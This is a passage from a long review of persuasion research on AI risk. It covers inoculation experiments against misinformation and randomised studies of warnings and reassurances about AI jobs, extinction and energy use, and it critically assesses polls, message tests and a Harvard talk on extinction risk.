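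After the headlines, participants read a misleading petition about one of the two subjects. It made their beliefs less accurate by about 0.09 points for climate change and 0.12 for genetically modified food, on a four-point scale. Among inoculated people, accuracy fell by 0.05 and 0.06, but the smaller drops could easily be due to chance. The petitions still measurably reduced accuracy in this group, so inoculation did not protect people completely, though it may have protected them partly. Inoculation may do more by steering people away from a misleading article than by protecting those who read it.

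### Short videos and social media

The work on techniques led to a series of 90-second videos that a company can show to millions of people. Roozenbeek, van der Linden and colleagues made five of them for *Psychological inoculation improves resilience against misinformation on social media* (2022), covering emotionally manipulative language, incoherent arguments, false dichotomies, scapegoating and personal attacks. The videos used jokes and cartoon clips so that viewers wouldn't suspect a political motive. One of the authors worked for Jigsaw, a unit of Google, which owns YouTube.

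In six randomised studies with 6,464 people, participants watched one of these videos or an unrelated one and then judged ten invented social media posts. Some posts used the technique and others were neutral versions of the same content. The researchers measured the difference between groups with Cohen's *d*, the number of standard deviations between their averages. A *d* of 0.5 means the average person in the treated group scored higher than about 69% of the control group.

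In the first five studies, one for each video, the effect on recognising the technique ranged from 0.28 to 0.68. The effects on telling trustworthy posts from untrustworthy ones (0.10 to 0.32) and on what people said they would share were smaller. People evidently find it easier to spot emotional language than to decide whether to trust or share a post that uses it. The manipulative posts were not necessarily false. Roozenbeek and colleagues scored people on whether they noticed a style of argument, which an accurate warning can also use.

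The researchers then ran two of the videos as advertisements on YouTube, where about 967,000 people watched one. Within a day, some viewers saw a headline and a question asking which technique it used. A demographically similar group who hadn't seen a video got the same question. Across 22,632 answers, the viewers did slightly better. The effect size (Cohen's *h*) was 0.09, which is about 4 or 5 percentage points when half the people answer correctly. This was just below 0.10, which the researchers had set beforehand as the smallest effect they would consider interesting. The test also asked about the technique directly and included the answer among the options, which doesn't happen when people scroll through a feed.

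Wang, Phillips and colleagues (2025), in *Limited effectiveness of psychological inoculation against misinformation in a social media feed*, did not ask participants the question. In four experiments, 3,832 people scrolled through an imitation social media feed, watched either the video about emotional language or another video, then kept scrolling. They could like or share posts. When the feed contained real tweets, the inoculation video had no effect on how often people liked or shared emotional ones. It also had no clear effect when the feed contained invented posts that used several manipulation techniques. It reduced sharing only when every post came from the earlier research on emotional language, and that effect was small (*d* = 0.16).

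A person who shares an emotional tweet after watching the video may still have learned from it, because an emotional tweet can be fair. This doesn't explain the results for the invented posts, which psychologists had written to be manipulative. People probably learned the lesson but didn't think of it while scrolling. Many people also see warnings about AI in a feed, so the laboratory results probably overstate how well inoculation would work there.

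### The average effect

John Banas and Stephen Rains pooled the older experiments in *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Inoculation Theory* (2010). Inoculation increased resistance more than no treatment did (*d* = 0.43), so the average inoculated person resisted an attack better than about two thirds of untreated people. Its advantage over supporting arguments was smaller (*d* = 0.22). These experiments mostly tested whether people kept an attitude they already had, which is different from judging whether a headline is true.

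The most widely cited pooled estimate for online misinformation comes from *Psychological Inoculation for Credibility Assessment, Sharing Intention, and Discernment of Misinformation* (Lu, Hu and colleagues, 2023), which combined 42 studies with 42,530 participants and reached a favourable conclusion. *Concerns Regarding the Methodology of a Psychological Inoculation Meta-Analysis on Misinformation* (Loughnan, van Stekelenburg and colleagues, 2025) raised serious objections to its methods. Two weeks earlier, Lu and colleagues had published a *Correction* (2025) acknowledging that they had included a study without random assignment, although their stated rule admitted only randomised trials. They reported that leaving it out made little difference. Until someone repeats the analysis independently, the figure of 0.43 is the safer summary, if it is read as a measure of resistance and not of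 good judgement.

### Better judgement or more distrust

Suppose a reader sees 100 true headlines and 100 false ones, and believes 80 of the true ones and 40 of the false ones. After inoculation, they believe 70 of the true ones and 30 of the false ones. An experimenter who showed only false headlines would report a success, since the reader now rejects 70 of them instead of 60. But the reader also believes 10 fewer true headlines, so they have become more suspicious with no sign of being better at telling true from false.

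General suspicion does more harm when false claims are rare. If 95 of every 100 headlines people see are true, and they become equally more likely to reject true and false ones, they will reject 19 more true headlines for every extra false one.

Signal detection theory separates response bias, a person's overall tendency to call things true or false, from discrimination, their ability to tell true from false. Researchers can measure discrimination as the probability that a person rates a randomly chosen true headline as more reliable than a randomly chosen false one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Somebody who lowers every rating by the same amount becomes more suspicious, but their discrimination score stays the same.

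Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2023), in *Gamified inoculation interventions do not improve discrimination between true and fake news*, applied this method to earlier studies of two online games, *Bad News* and *Go Viral!*. In *Bad News*, which more than a million people have played, players learn manipulation techniques by building a following with invented news. The original studies had found that players trusted false headlines less after playing. The reanalysis showed that when the true and false headlines were comparable, players had mostly become more willing to call any headline false, and were no better at telling true headlines from false ones.

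An Indian study of *Bad News* with 1,002 people was an exception and found a sizeable improvement in discrimination. But everyone saw one set of headlines before the game and another afterwards, and the later set may have been easier. *Re-examining the bad news game* (Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham, 2025) used the same headlines with 150 Indian participants and swapped the order of the sets for half of them. The improvement disappeared. The increase in suspicion disappeared too, which doesn't fit the critics' own view that the game makes people more suspicious. The sample was too small to rule out a slight improvement.

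The researchers who developed the modern treatments replied with a much larger analysis. *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation* (Simchon, Zipori and colleagues, 2025) reanalysed 33 experiments with 37,025 participants and found that both games and videos helped people tell reliable information from misinformation without making them more suspicious overall.

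The psychologist Tom Stafford reviewed the exchange for a general audience in *Helping people spot misinformation*. He was impressed by the reply but pointed out that all 33 experiments came from the research group defending its own work. If those experiments share a flaw, such as false headlines that are unrealistically easy to spot, adding more of them doesn't help. Stafford also cited a 2024 paper by Emma Hoes and colleagues as independent support for the critics. Its participants became more sceptical of true information as well as false, but it tested fact-checks, media literacy tips and news coverage of misinformation, so its results bear on inoculation only indirectly.

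The Dartmouth experiment is more relevant because it came from outside both camps. Inoculated people became much warier of headlines that cited fake experts but hardly any warier of those that cited real ones. Inoculation therefore improved their discernment, at least for headlines with the sign they had just learned to look for.

Both sides may therefore be right about different tasks. People who have learned a technique can tell true items from false ones when only the false ones use it openly. When true and false items look much alike, the lesson gives people only suspicion to go on. Arguments about AI are mostly of this second, harder kind. Sound and unsound warnings can use equally alarming language and cite equally eminent people, and sound and unsound reassurances can look just as alike. A treatment against "AI hype" or "AI doom" therefore may not make people better at judging which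 claims to believe.

### Inoculation without truth on its side

The procedure does not test whether the protected belief is true. A treatment needs a warning, a weakened argument and a reply that the audience finds convincing, and a skilled writer can supply all three for a false belief. The climate researchers could have turned people against the scientific consensus by warning them about activist scientists and refuting a weak version of the argument for it. Inoculation theory did not require them to protect the consensus; they chose to because the evidence supports it.

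In *Inoculation in Political Campaign Communication* (1988), Michael Pfau and Michael Burgoon studied South Dakota voters during the 1986 Senate race. Voters who read an answer to a criticism of their candidate before hearing the criticism were less swayed by it, and the method did not require the candidate to deserve their support.

Companies can also use inoculation. Burgoon, Pfau and Thomas Birk studied issue advertising, in which a company argues for its position on a public question instead of selling a product. In *An Inoculation Theory Explanation for the Effects of Corporate Issue/Advocacy Advertising Campaigns* (1995), they proposed that such advertising does more to protect existing supporters than to convert opponents. They tested this with advertisements by the oil company Mobil. People who had read the advertisements lost less of their support for Mobil's position when they later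 read an attack on it, and their opinion of the company also fell less.

A poll taken at the end of a campaign like this might show no change even if the campaign had worked, because the benefit appears only when people encounter a warning. Going by McGuire's experiments, an advertisement that lists the benefits of AI might raise approval for a while but leave people defenceless against a warning, whereas one that mentions a common worry and answers it should give more lasting protection. The audience to watch would be people who already like AI.

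The Institute for PR, a research organisation for the public relations profession, recommends inoculation to its readers based on the experiments by Cook and colleagues. It describes the technique as a way to neutralise misinformation, which leaves the client to decide what counts as misinformation. AI companies and groups that campaign against them could both follow this advice in good faith.

### A test with warnings about AI

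With some changes, the petition study's design could be used to test inoculation on AI. It would need a group that hears the warning's main points twice, to separate the effect of inoculation from that of repetition. To test the opposite case, it would also need groups whose treatment prepares them to resist the warning itself.

| Group | What people read, in order |
|---|---|
| A | An unrelated text |
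| B | An AI-risk message |
| C | A counter-message |
| D | The AI-risk message, then the counter-message |
| E | The AI-risk message, its main points again, then the counter-message |
| F | The AI-risk message, an inoculation against the counter-message, then the counter-message |
| G | An inoculation against the AI-risk message |
| H | An inoculation against the AI-risk message, then the message |

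If concern about AI is higher in group F than in group D, preparing people for the counter-message preserved some of the warning's effect. If it is also higher than in group E, refutation preserved more of that effect than repetition did. To see whether inoculation can make people resist the warning itself, researchers would compare how much the warning raises concern in people who were not inoculated (from A to B) and in people who were (from G to H). Comparing only B with H would be a mistake, because the inoculation might lower concern by itself.

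Such an experiment would have to be large. Suppose the warning raises the share of concerned people by 6 percentage points, the counter-message cancels the whole increase, and inoculation preserves two thirds of it. Groups D and F would differ by 4 points, and researchers would need about 2,400 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting this. If inoculation preserved only a third, they would need about 9,700 per group. Comparing two increases, A to B and G to H, would require twice as many people per group to detect an effect of the same size. Asking for a rating from 0 to 100 both before and after the messages, as van der Linden and colleagues did, should reduce these numbers.

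Specialists disagree about extinction from AI, so the warning could not use a consensus figure like the 97% in the climate study's pie chart and would have to make an argument instead. Researchers would also need to ask people about the risk itself and their support for particular policies, because the climate treatments changed people's estimates of scientific opinion but little else.

Participants should also rate a mix of alarming and reassuring claims about AI, so that researchers can tell discernment from distrust. Specialists who worry about extinction and specialists who don't would choose the claims together, keeping only those that both groups consider well supported or both consider poorly supported. An inoculation has improved people's judgement if it lowers belief in the poorly supported claims but not in the well-supported ones. If it lowers belief in both equally, it has made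 people more suspicious, whichever side it was meant to help. Each group should write the inoculation for its own side and check the other's for fairness, so that a difference in the results doesn't merely reflect better writing on one side.

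## Randomised experiments with messages about AI

Experiments with messages about AI have been simpler than the one sketched above. Researchers show people a warning, good news or both, and ask for their opinions a few minutes later. None of the studies discussed here prepared people for a message, so they give no direct evidence on inoculation. Two of them do show what can happen to a warning's effect when people also hear the other side.

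### An invented politician on AI and jobs

The largest experiment tested messages about jobs and the economy, not extinction. In *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) surveyed 11,418 adults in the United States, Germany and Italy in October and early November 2024. The researchers randomly assigned each person to read nothing or one of three statements by a fictitious politician. In the optimistic statement, the politician predicted higher productivity and new jobs, and promised policies to promote automation and AI. In the pessimistic one, he predicted worse working conditions and fewer jobs, and promised to protect workers. In the balanced one, he called the future uncertain, described both the gains and the losses, and promised both kinds of policy. People who read a statement had to answer questions about it correctly before they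 could continue.

The researchers then asked whether politicians should intervene on automation and AI, and invited people to give two arguments for their answer. They also offered three Change.org petitions that matched the three statements. In the control group, 64% wanted politicians to intervene and 45% were willing to sign a petition. The table shows how the statements changed these and other answers, in percentage points compared with the control group.

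| Answer | Optimistic statement | Balanced statement | Pessimistic statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politicians should intervene | −2.6 | +4.0 | +6.7 |
| Mentions job losses as an argument | −2.9 | +5.5 | +12.1 |
| Willing to sign any petition | −3.0 | −3.5 | no clear effect |

Adding the good news reduced the pessimistic statement's effect on demand for intervention by 2.7 points, or about 40%. The combined effect was therefore close to the sum of the two separate effects (6.7 − 2.6 = 4.1 points). In the climate petition study, by contrast, the counter-message weakened the consensus message far more than its separate effect would have suggested. If the jobs result is typical, people who hear both sides of the argument about AI let each side move them a little instead of returning to their first guess.

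However, a rough calculation from the group sizes gives a 95% confidence interval of about 0 to 5 points for the 2.7-point gap, so the good news may have removed almost none of the warning's effect or as much as three quarters of it. The balanced statement was also much gentler than a typical counter-message. One speaker presented both sides and still promised to protect workers, and nobody told the participants that the warning was wrong or that the person giving it had something to gain from it.

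The balanced statement did worse on the arguments participants gave, keeping less than half of the pessimistic statement's effect on how often they mentioned job losses. If the effects of its two sides had simply added together, it would have kept three quarters. One possible reason for the shortfall is that participants had space for only two arguments, and the balanced statement had given them more to choose from.

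The results for support for specific policies differed from those for wanting politicians to act in general. All three statements, including the optimistic one, slightly raised support for regulation, redistribution and education, by similar amounts. Reading any political statement about AI may simply have made people inclined to select more policies. However, the pessimistic statement produced clearly more support than the optimistic one for taxing firms that use robots.

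The petitions are the study's closest test of whether warnings mobilise people. The pessimistic statement made more people want politicians to act, but it did not make more people willing to sign a petition asking them to. The optimistic statement mainly made people less willing to sign the pessimistic petition, and the balanced statement mainly made them less willing to sign the optimistic one. Battiston and colleagues conclude that politicising AI reduces its power to mobilise people. Their results support this for the optimistic and balanced statements, but not for the pessimistic one, which had no clear effect on willingness to sign in either direction.

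They also conclude that the statements reduced polarisation. They measure this by the relative frequency of the optimistic and pessimistic petitions, which can change when people decide not to sign anything, even if nobody's opinion has become more moderate. The views people expressed before reading provide better evidence. The optimistic statement lowered demand for intervention only among people who had started out pessimistic, while the other two raised mentions of job losses mostly among people who had started out optimistic. This suggests that people who disagreed with a statement did not respond by holding their original view more strongly. Part of this pattern probably arises because people who were going to mention job losses anyway can't be persuaded to start. However, the statements increased polarisation among people over 65, people who disliked technology and people whose occupations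 were highly exposed to AI.

The politician was fictional, so participants had no party cue to follow. The result might differ if one real party adopted the warning and its rival adopted the reassurance. The paper is a discussion paper and has not been peer reviewed. The effects on policy preferences had disappeared when the researchers surveyed some of the same people again about two months later.

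### Arguments for extinction, with and without the replies

A set of small polls from 2024 produced a more dramatic result. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, reported them in a blog post, *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*. The group asked Americans how likely it was that very advanced AI would cause humanity to go extinct or be "substantially disempowered". It then showed each person an argument, asked how compelling it was, and repeated the first question.

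In the first poll, each argument appeared with counterarguments listed beneath it. Far more people lowered their estimate than raised it, often while describing the argument as fairly compelling. The pollsters suspected that the counterarguments were the cause and removed them from later polls, where the average estimate rose. Among people who saw counterarguments, 21 lowered their estimate, 7 raised it and 12 kept it the same. In the main poll, which had 500 participants and no counterarguments, 20% raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and 65% kept it the same. The average rose by about 1.3 percentage points.

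Taken at face value, this means that a warning with its rebuttals attached is worse than no warning. There is little evidence for that, though it could be true. Somebody who had never thought about the subject might learn from the rebuttals that the case has many known weaknesses.

Only 40 people saw counterarguments. If everyone who changed their answer had been equally likely to go up or down, a split as uneven as 21 to 7 would occur about one time in 80, so chance is not the most likely explanation. The more serious problem is that people were not randomly assigned to see counterarguments. Different people took part in different polls, and the polls may have differed in other ways too. One hint of this is that 70% of the people who saw counterarguments changed their answer, compared with 35% in the main poll. AI Impacts noticed that people who answered with a slider moved more in both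 directions, since it is hard to hit the same number twice, and that people who chose from buttons gave lower estimates from the start. A change in how people entered their answers could therefore have contributed to the difference between polls.

The polls also lacked a group that answered the question twice and read nothing relevant in between. They did include a dummy argument, which was introduced like the others as an argument that AI might threaten humanity but claimed only that AI might contribute a great deal to the production of music. Participants found it the third most compelling of the eleven. It was also the third worst at raising estimates, which is more reassuring, but the pollsters thought that overall it performed much like the real arguments. If people respond to a text about music much as they do to a text about losing control of AI, a rise of 1.3 points is poor evidence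 that they followed the reasoning.

Some individual answers were hard to interpret. One participant, for example, rated an argument 4 out of 5 but cut their estimate from 26% to zero. If the 500 people were divided evenly among the eleven arguments, only about 45 read each one, so the ranking of the real arguments also deserves little weight.

The argument from expert opinion, that many specialists take the danger seriously, did worst in that ranking at raising estimates. A reader of the post pointed out that this argument mentioned 5% as an example of the probability experts give. Before reading anything, participants had a median estimate of 11% and an average of 24%. Someone who starts at 11% and moves down after hearing that experts think 5% has believed the message rather than rejected it. Campaigners who quote expert probabilities to alarm people may likewise lower the estimates of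 anyone who starts with a higher one.

The jobs experiment is much better evidence of how opposing arguments affect a warning, because it was large and randomised. Those arguments weakened the warning, but it still worked. No experiment with a proper control group has yet tested whether rebuttals can turn a warning about extinction into a reassurance. Such a test should also try following each counterargument with a reply, as the same reader suggested.

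### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

Critics of extinction warnings often say the warnings distract from harms that AI is already causing. This counter-message is unusual because a person can accept it without deciding whether extinction is likely. *Big bang, low bar*, an article on how societies discuss extreme risks, quotes a 2023 *Nature* editorial that called on people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" when AI poses risks today. According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, the British House of Lords also warned that exaggerated fears for human existence must not distract policymakers from more immediate problems such as cyberattacks and disinformation.

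*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), a philosophical analysis, sets out some of the objection's causal claims as premises: talk of extinction increases hype and investment, makes technology executives prominent in the debate, and lets companies steer public discussion towards future risks. For the objection to succeed, extinction talk must cause these things, and they must then take attention away from present harms. The analysis finds gaps at both steps. It accepts that executives who resist regulation could be a distraction, but notes that companies also show strong concern about immediate harms, which can damage their brands.

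In a simpler version about individuals, people who hear about extinction worry less about everything else. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three online experiments with 10,800 people, mostly Americans and some Britons, between February and June 2024. One group read five headlines and opening passages about AI as a threat to humanity. Other groups read about present harms or about the benefits of AI, and a control group read nothing. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*, so that differences in tone between newspapers would not affect the results.

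Participants then rated whether AI was capable of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years and how great their impact would be. The extinction headlines raised the rating of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. If the headlines also distracted people, ratings of present harms should have fallen. These are the changes compared with the control group:

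| Rating of present harms | Experiment | Scale | Change | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI is capable of causing them | First | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| AI is capable of causing them | Third | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| AI is capable of causing them | Third | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | Second | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | Third | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact | Second | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
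| Impact | Third | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

A p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the headlines had no effect. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and with that many tests, three or four would fall below the usual threshold of 0.05 by chance alone. The adjusted p-values account for this.

Six of the seven changes were increases, and the only change that is clearly more than chance is one of these. The exception, a fall of 0.42 in the perceived impact of present harms, is what the critics would predict, and it narrowly misses the threshold for statistical significance. The researchers repeated the question with more people in the third experiment and did not find a fall again. The confidence interval in that experiment, calculated from the reported p-value, ran from about −0.2 to +0.4. This range is compatible with a slight distraction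 from present harms, but not with one as large as in the second experiment.

Whatever they had read, participants also considered present harms more likely than catastrophic ones, and rated AI as more capable of causing them. The authors do not seem to have hoped for a result that defends extinction warnings. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a commentary from the other side of the debate, noted that Hoes had announced the result with a dismissive reference to "sci-fi doom", and that any bias on her part would therefore have run against the finding.

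The study is good evidence that a few extinction headlines do not make people dismiss bias or misinformation. It is weaker evidence about priorities, because it measures distraction by having people rate each danger separately. They can rate every danger highly without having to choose between them, as a legislature with time for only one bill would. Someone could still rate job losses as very serious while giving their only donation to a group that works on extinction.

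Experiments that show headlines to individuals also cannot establish what happens in ministries, funding bodies and newsrooms. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, treats the experiments as evidence against the claim that talk of extinction distracts individuals from present problems, but leaves open whether it affects institutions' agendas, research funding, expertise and the attention of regulators. In a press release from her employer, the University of Zurich, Hoes was more cautious than the title of her paper, saying that discussion of long-term risks "is not automatically occurring at the expense of alertness to present problems".

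The evidence above concerns whether the objection is true, but the experiments did not test whether it persuades people. To test this, researchers would have to show people an extinction warning, tell some of them that such warnings are a distraction, and measure whether that lowers their concern about extinction. The objection could be persuasive even if it is mistaken, because it lets people set the warning aside and still feel responsible.

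### Good news and bad news compared

AI's electricity use has become a common complaint, and companies reply that AI can also save energy. Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, tested both messages on 2,142 Americans. One short text described how AI could make buildings more efficient and help monitor the environment. The other described the energy AI uses and the carbon emissions it causes. Half the readers of each text were told it came from a scientist, and the other half were told it came from a news outlet.

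The control group averaged 8.5 on a scale from −100 to 100, where positive numbers meant that AI would be good for the environment. The good news raised the average by about 21 points and the bad news lowered it by about 29. These shifts are large, but they concern the subject the texts had just discussed. Support for stricter environmental regulation of AI companies, measured on a scale of the same length, rose by only about 5 points after the bad news. It fell by about 4 after the good news, though that fall could be due to chance. A message can evidently change what people believe about a danger without changing most of their policy views. The climate inoculations had similarly narrow effects.

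The unfavourable text about energy use also changed other opinions. People who read it expected AI to be worse for humanity in general, by about 10 points, and said they would use it less in future. The favourable text had neither effect. Brodeur and colleagues suggest this may be because the favourable text was about buildings, while the unfavourable one was about AI as a whole. People's worries might not affect their choices as shoppers, since reading the unfavourable text made no clear difference to whether they preferred a smart thermostat to an ordinary one.

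Whether the text came from a scientist or a news outlet made little difference. It affected only one of many answers, how much people wanted a refrigerator with AI in it, and a single result like that could easily be a coincidence. This does not show that attacks on a messenger are harmless, because neither messenger had been attacked and most people presumably had no particular reason to distrust either on energy. Using a company executive or a well-known campaigner as the messenger would be a more demanding test.

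In an experiment conducted in May 2024 and published in *Science Communication* in 2025, participants read a mock news article of just over 400 words on either the benefits or the risks of AI for jobs, health care, public safety and education. A control group read only a definition of AI. On a seven-point scale, the favourable article improved people's expectations of AI's effects in these areas by 0.4 points, and the unfavourable one worsened them by 0.8. The unfavourable article also raised support for federal regulation by 0.2 points, while the favourable one did not lower it.

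Those effects may be somewhat overestimated. The researchers excluded anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on an article, but they could not do the same in the control group, which had no article to read. The article groups were therefore left with more patient readers than the control group. Random assignment protects against this kind of difference only if researchers apply the same exclusion rule to every group.

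Shorter messages change opinions much less. In an earlier American experiment by Brewer, Wilson and their colleagues, some people read a single sentence about AI that either promised social progress or mentioned dangers and the possible end of humanity. Support for developing AI was 58% among people who had read neither version, 59% after the hopeful one and 55% after the gloomy one. Some participants also saw pictures, including menacing robots from films, but the pictures made no difference on their own.

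In each of these experiments, the bad news moved people further than the good news, at least on the main question. The same was true of the invented politician's statements, although most of his audience already expected AI to destroy jobs and so had less to learn from the pessimistic one. If bad news really is stronger, reassurance of the same length will not completely undo a warning. But nobody matched the texts for quality, and the pattern has exceptions. Brodeur and colleagues found that good news changed support for government subsidies of AI-controlled heating and cooling more than bad news did. Telling people that AI will help doctors also does not rebut their reasons for worrying about it, and a counter-message that addressed those reasons might do more.

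### The message test in which extinction came last

Some AI safety campaigners now advise against talking about extinction at all, partly because of a test by Trippenbach and colleagues. In October 2025, they showed 1,063 Americans messages on six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. Messages about jobs ranked first, those about children also did well, and those about existential risk ranked last. Existential risk was the worst or second-worst theme for most groups, though it ranked fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

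The method, called maximum difference scaling or MaxDiff, is common in market research. There were 18 messages, three for each theme. Each participant answered 15 questions, each showing four messages chosen at random, and picked the most and least compelling of the four. On average, each person saw each message three or four times. Counting how often people picked a message as most or least compelling gives it a score relative to the others. This has an advantage over asking for marks out of ten, because many people give high marks to everything.

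However, the ranking does not measure persuasion. Everyone saw a mixture of messages, so no group read only about extinction and no control group read nothing. The researchers randomised which messages appeared together, but did not randomly assign people to receive different messages. They also did not compare opinions before and after. A message could therefore rank last and still persuade people, or rank first without persuading anyone. For example, if a message about jobs raised concern about AI by 6 points and a message about extinction raised it by 5, the extinction message could lose nearly every comparison and still be worth sending, particularly if hardly anyone had heard it before.

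People may also have picked the messages they already agreed with. More Americans see a high risk of job losses than of extinction, so more people probably agree with a message about jobs before they read it. Knowing this is useful for rallying those people, but less useful for finding out which message changes the minds of people who don't yet agree.

Participants may not be good judges of what persuades them. AI Impacts found only a loose relationship between how compelling people called an argument and how far they changed their estimate after reading it. The evidence on messages about jobs raises a similar doubt. Trippenbach and colleagues looked for messages that would make people sign a petition or contact a representative, and found that those about jobs did best. In Battiston and colleagues' experiment, giving people a pessimistic statement about jobs did not make them more willing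 to sign petitions. The studies differ in date, country and wording, so the second does not refute the first. But people in Trippenbach and colleagues' own focus groups cared deeply about jobs and rarely connected the danger to politics, often because they thought retraining was their own responsibility.

Each theme had three messages, so one unpopular message can lower a theme's average considerably. In the mental health theme, a message about an AI therapist that made its user doubt what was real had this effect. The other two messages averaged about zero, meaning that people picked them as best and as worst almost equally often. The low score for existential risk may likewise reflect the three messages chosen as well as the subject.

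The people who wrote the messages already had a view on which themes would work best. Trippenbach and Scala work for the Seismic Foundation, which studies how to engage the public on AI risk, and their co-authors work for the agency Blue State and the think tank Centre for Future Generations. Some months before the test, Seismic's own polling had pointed to jobs and relationships as the best themes, and Trippenbach and colleagues present the test as validation of that approach. They want to mobilise the public, not defend AI companies, and because they take extinction seriously, they had some reason to hope that messages about it would do well. They also kept the messages similar in length. Even so, someone who expects a theme to fail may write weaker sentences for it without noticing. An independent group could check this by having supporters of each theme write its messages and then randomly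 assigning people to read one theme each.

### What a single survey cannot capture

All these experiments gave people a reason to read. Battiston and colleagues did not let anyone continue until they had understood the statement, and the mock-article experiment excluded people who rushed. Outside a survey, people who find the subject tedious or frightening scroll past it. The results therefore apply to people who have taken in the message, and a message that works well on them may fail in practice because few others finish reading it. Several theories predict that people avoid frightening messages, but these experiments could detect little avoidance because they made it difficult.

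By 2024, many participants in the control groups must already have seen news about AI, films about hostile machines or warnings from well-known scientists. An experiment therefore measures the effect of one more message. If earlier warnings had already persuaded everyone they were going to persuade, a new one would show no effect, even though warnings in general had been very effective. An experiment can also overstate what a text taught people, because the text may only have reminded them of worries they already had.

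Most of the experiments also date from 2024. Since then, opinion about AI in the United States has become more political, and people who had no firm view may now have one, along with answers to the usual arguments. Battiston and colleagues found that the drop in willingness to sign petitions came from people without well-defined views, so such effects may be smaller today. The participants were members of the public, and specialists may respond differently. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) describes a study that randomly assigned readings on AI safety to experts.

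Survey participants don't have to act on their answers. In the jobs experiment, almost 43% of all participants said they would sign a petition, but only about 3% of all participants signed it when they received a link at the end. Some of those who said they would sign but didn't may have lost interest in the intervening minutes, and others probably never meant it. Participants can also often guess what a researcher is looking for, and someone who has just read an article about the dangers of AI may report more concern because that seems to be expected. A difference of 3 or 4 points in what people say they would do could therefore correspond to a much smaller difference in what they do, or to no difference at all.

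These studies also have each participant read a message once, alone. In a real campaign, people hear the same claim many times from different speakers, discuss it with friends, and see others accept or ridicule it. Repetition could strengthen a weak effect and a friend's ridicule could erase a strong one, but a ten-minute questionnaire is too short to capture either process.

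## Talks, focus groups and expert debates about AI risk

Outside a survey, people who hear about AI risk can usually ask questions, raise objections and talk it over. Researchers have followed a few groups through such exchanges, which lasted from an hour to two months. Because the groups were small and most members already had some interest in the subject, these studies are less informative about public opinion than the experiments above. They do, however, better show how people respond to an argument when they have time to question it.

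### A talk at Harvard

On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares spoke at Harvard University about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and has warned of extinction from AI for years. He talked for 13 minutes, spent 35 minutes in conversation with Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, and then took questions from the audience. Kestin had collected objections beforehand, including that language models learn from human writing and may therefore understand human values better than earlier kinds of AI. The audience heard these objections together with Soares's replies. AI Impacts never tried that combination in its polls.

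In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) asked audience members before and after the event how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment if AI companies carried on largely unimpeded. About 180 people attended, and 89 answered both times. Their median estimate rose from 50% to 70%.

The medians make the change look bigger than it was. People chose from seven ranges, such as 40–60%, and the two medians are the midpoints of neighbouring ranges. A median can jump a whole range when a few people near the middle change their answers. The average rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 61% of respondents chose the same range both times. Of the other 35 people, 29 moved up and 6 moved down.

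How far people moved depended on how much they already knew:

| Heard about the subject before | People | Moved up | Unchanged | Moved down | Average change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 40% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 52% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 75% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 80% | 20% | −4 |

The result in the bottom row comes from two people who lowered their estimates. If the ten experts had been as likely to raise their estimates as the group in the row above, there would still have been about an 8% chance that none of them would do so. It is therefore unclear whether experts reacted differently from other well-informed people.

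The study had no control group. Outside events can hardly explain a change within an hour, but people may have given the answer that Soares seemed to want, and anonymity only reduces this pressure. Kestin and Soares note that people who raised their estimates also tended to become more confident, and take this as evidence of real changes of mind, but a wish to agree with the speaker could raise both answers. Another 40 people answered only the first survey. If people who disliked the talk were more likely to skip the second, the results overstate the talk's effect. An organiser with more applicants than seats could solve most of these problems by allocating seats by lot and also surveying the people who didn't get in, ideally after they had heard a talk on something else.

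The audience was also unusually sympathetic. Before Soares spoke, 93% agreed with the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction, compared with 70% of American voters in a 2023 poll and about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in a 2024 survey. Few people in the room were inclined to reject the warning, so their answers are weak evidence of how doubters would have reacted. The speaker and the moderator wrote the paper, which gave them an interest in the result, though they discuss most of these weaknesses.

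Confidence rose most among people who had heard only a little about the subject, by 0.8 points on a five-point scale. In experiments by Tormala and Petty, people who became more certain of an opinion also resisted the next message better. Soares's newcomers might therefore be harder to talk out of their new view than we would expect given how recently they formed it, unless their confidence came from the mood of the evening and faded afterward.

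### Readings for AI specialists

Severin Field tried to persuade a more sceptical group for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*. He emailed 1,090 people with experience in machine learning, most of whom had published at a leading conference, and 111 replied. Each respondent read one of four texts, assigned at random. In one, Stuart Russell, who co-wrote a standard AI textbook, explained why AI might escape human control. In the second, Bill Joy, a computer engineer, warned about dangerous technologies in general. In the third, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, described a dramatic near future. The fourth, a magazine article about preventing misuse of AI, did not mention extinction and served as a baseline.

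The specialists rated nine statements, such as "catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated", before and after reading. Their answers moved slightly towards concern, but chance could explain the shift.

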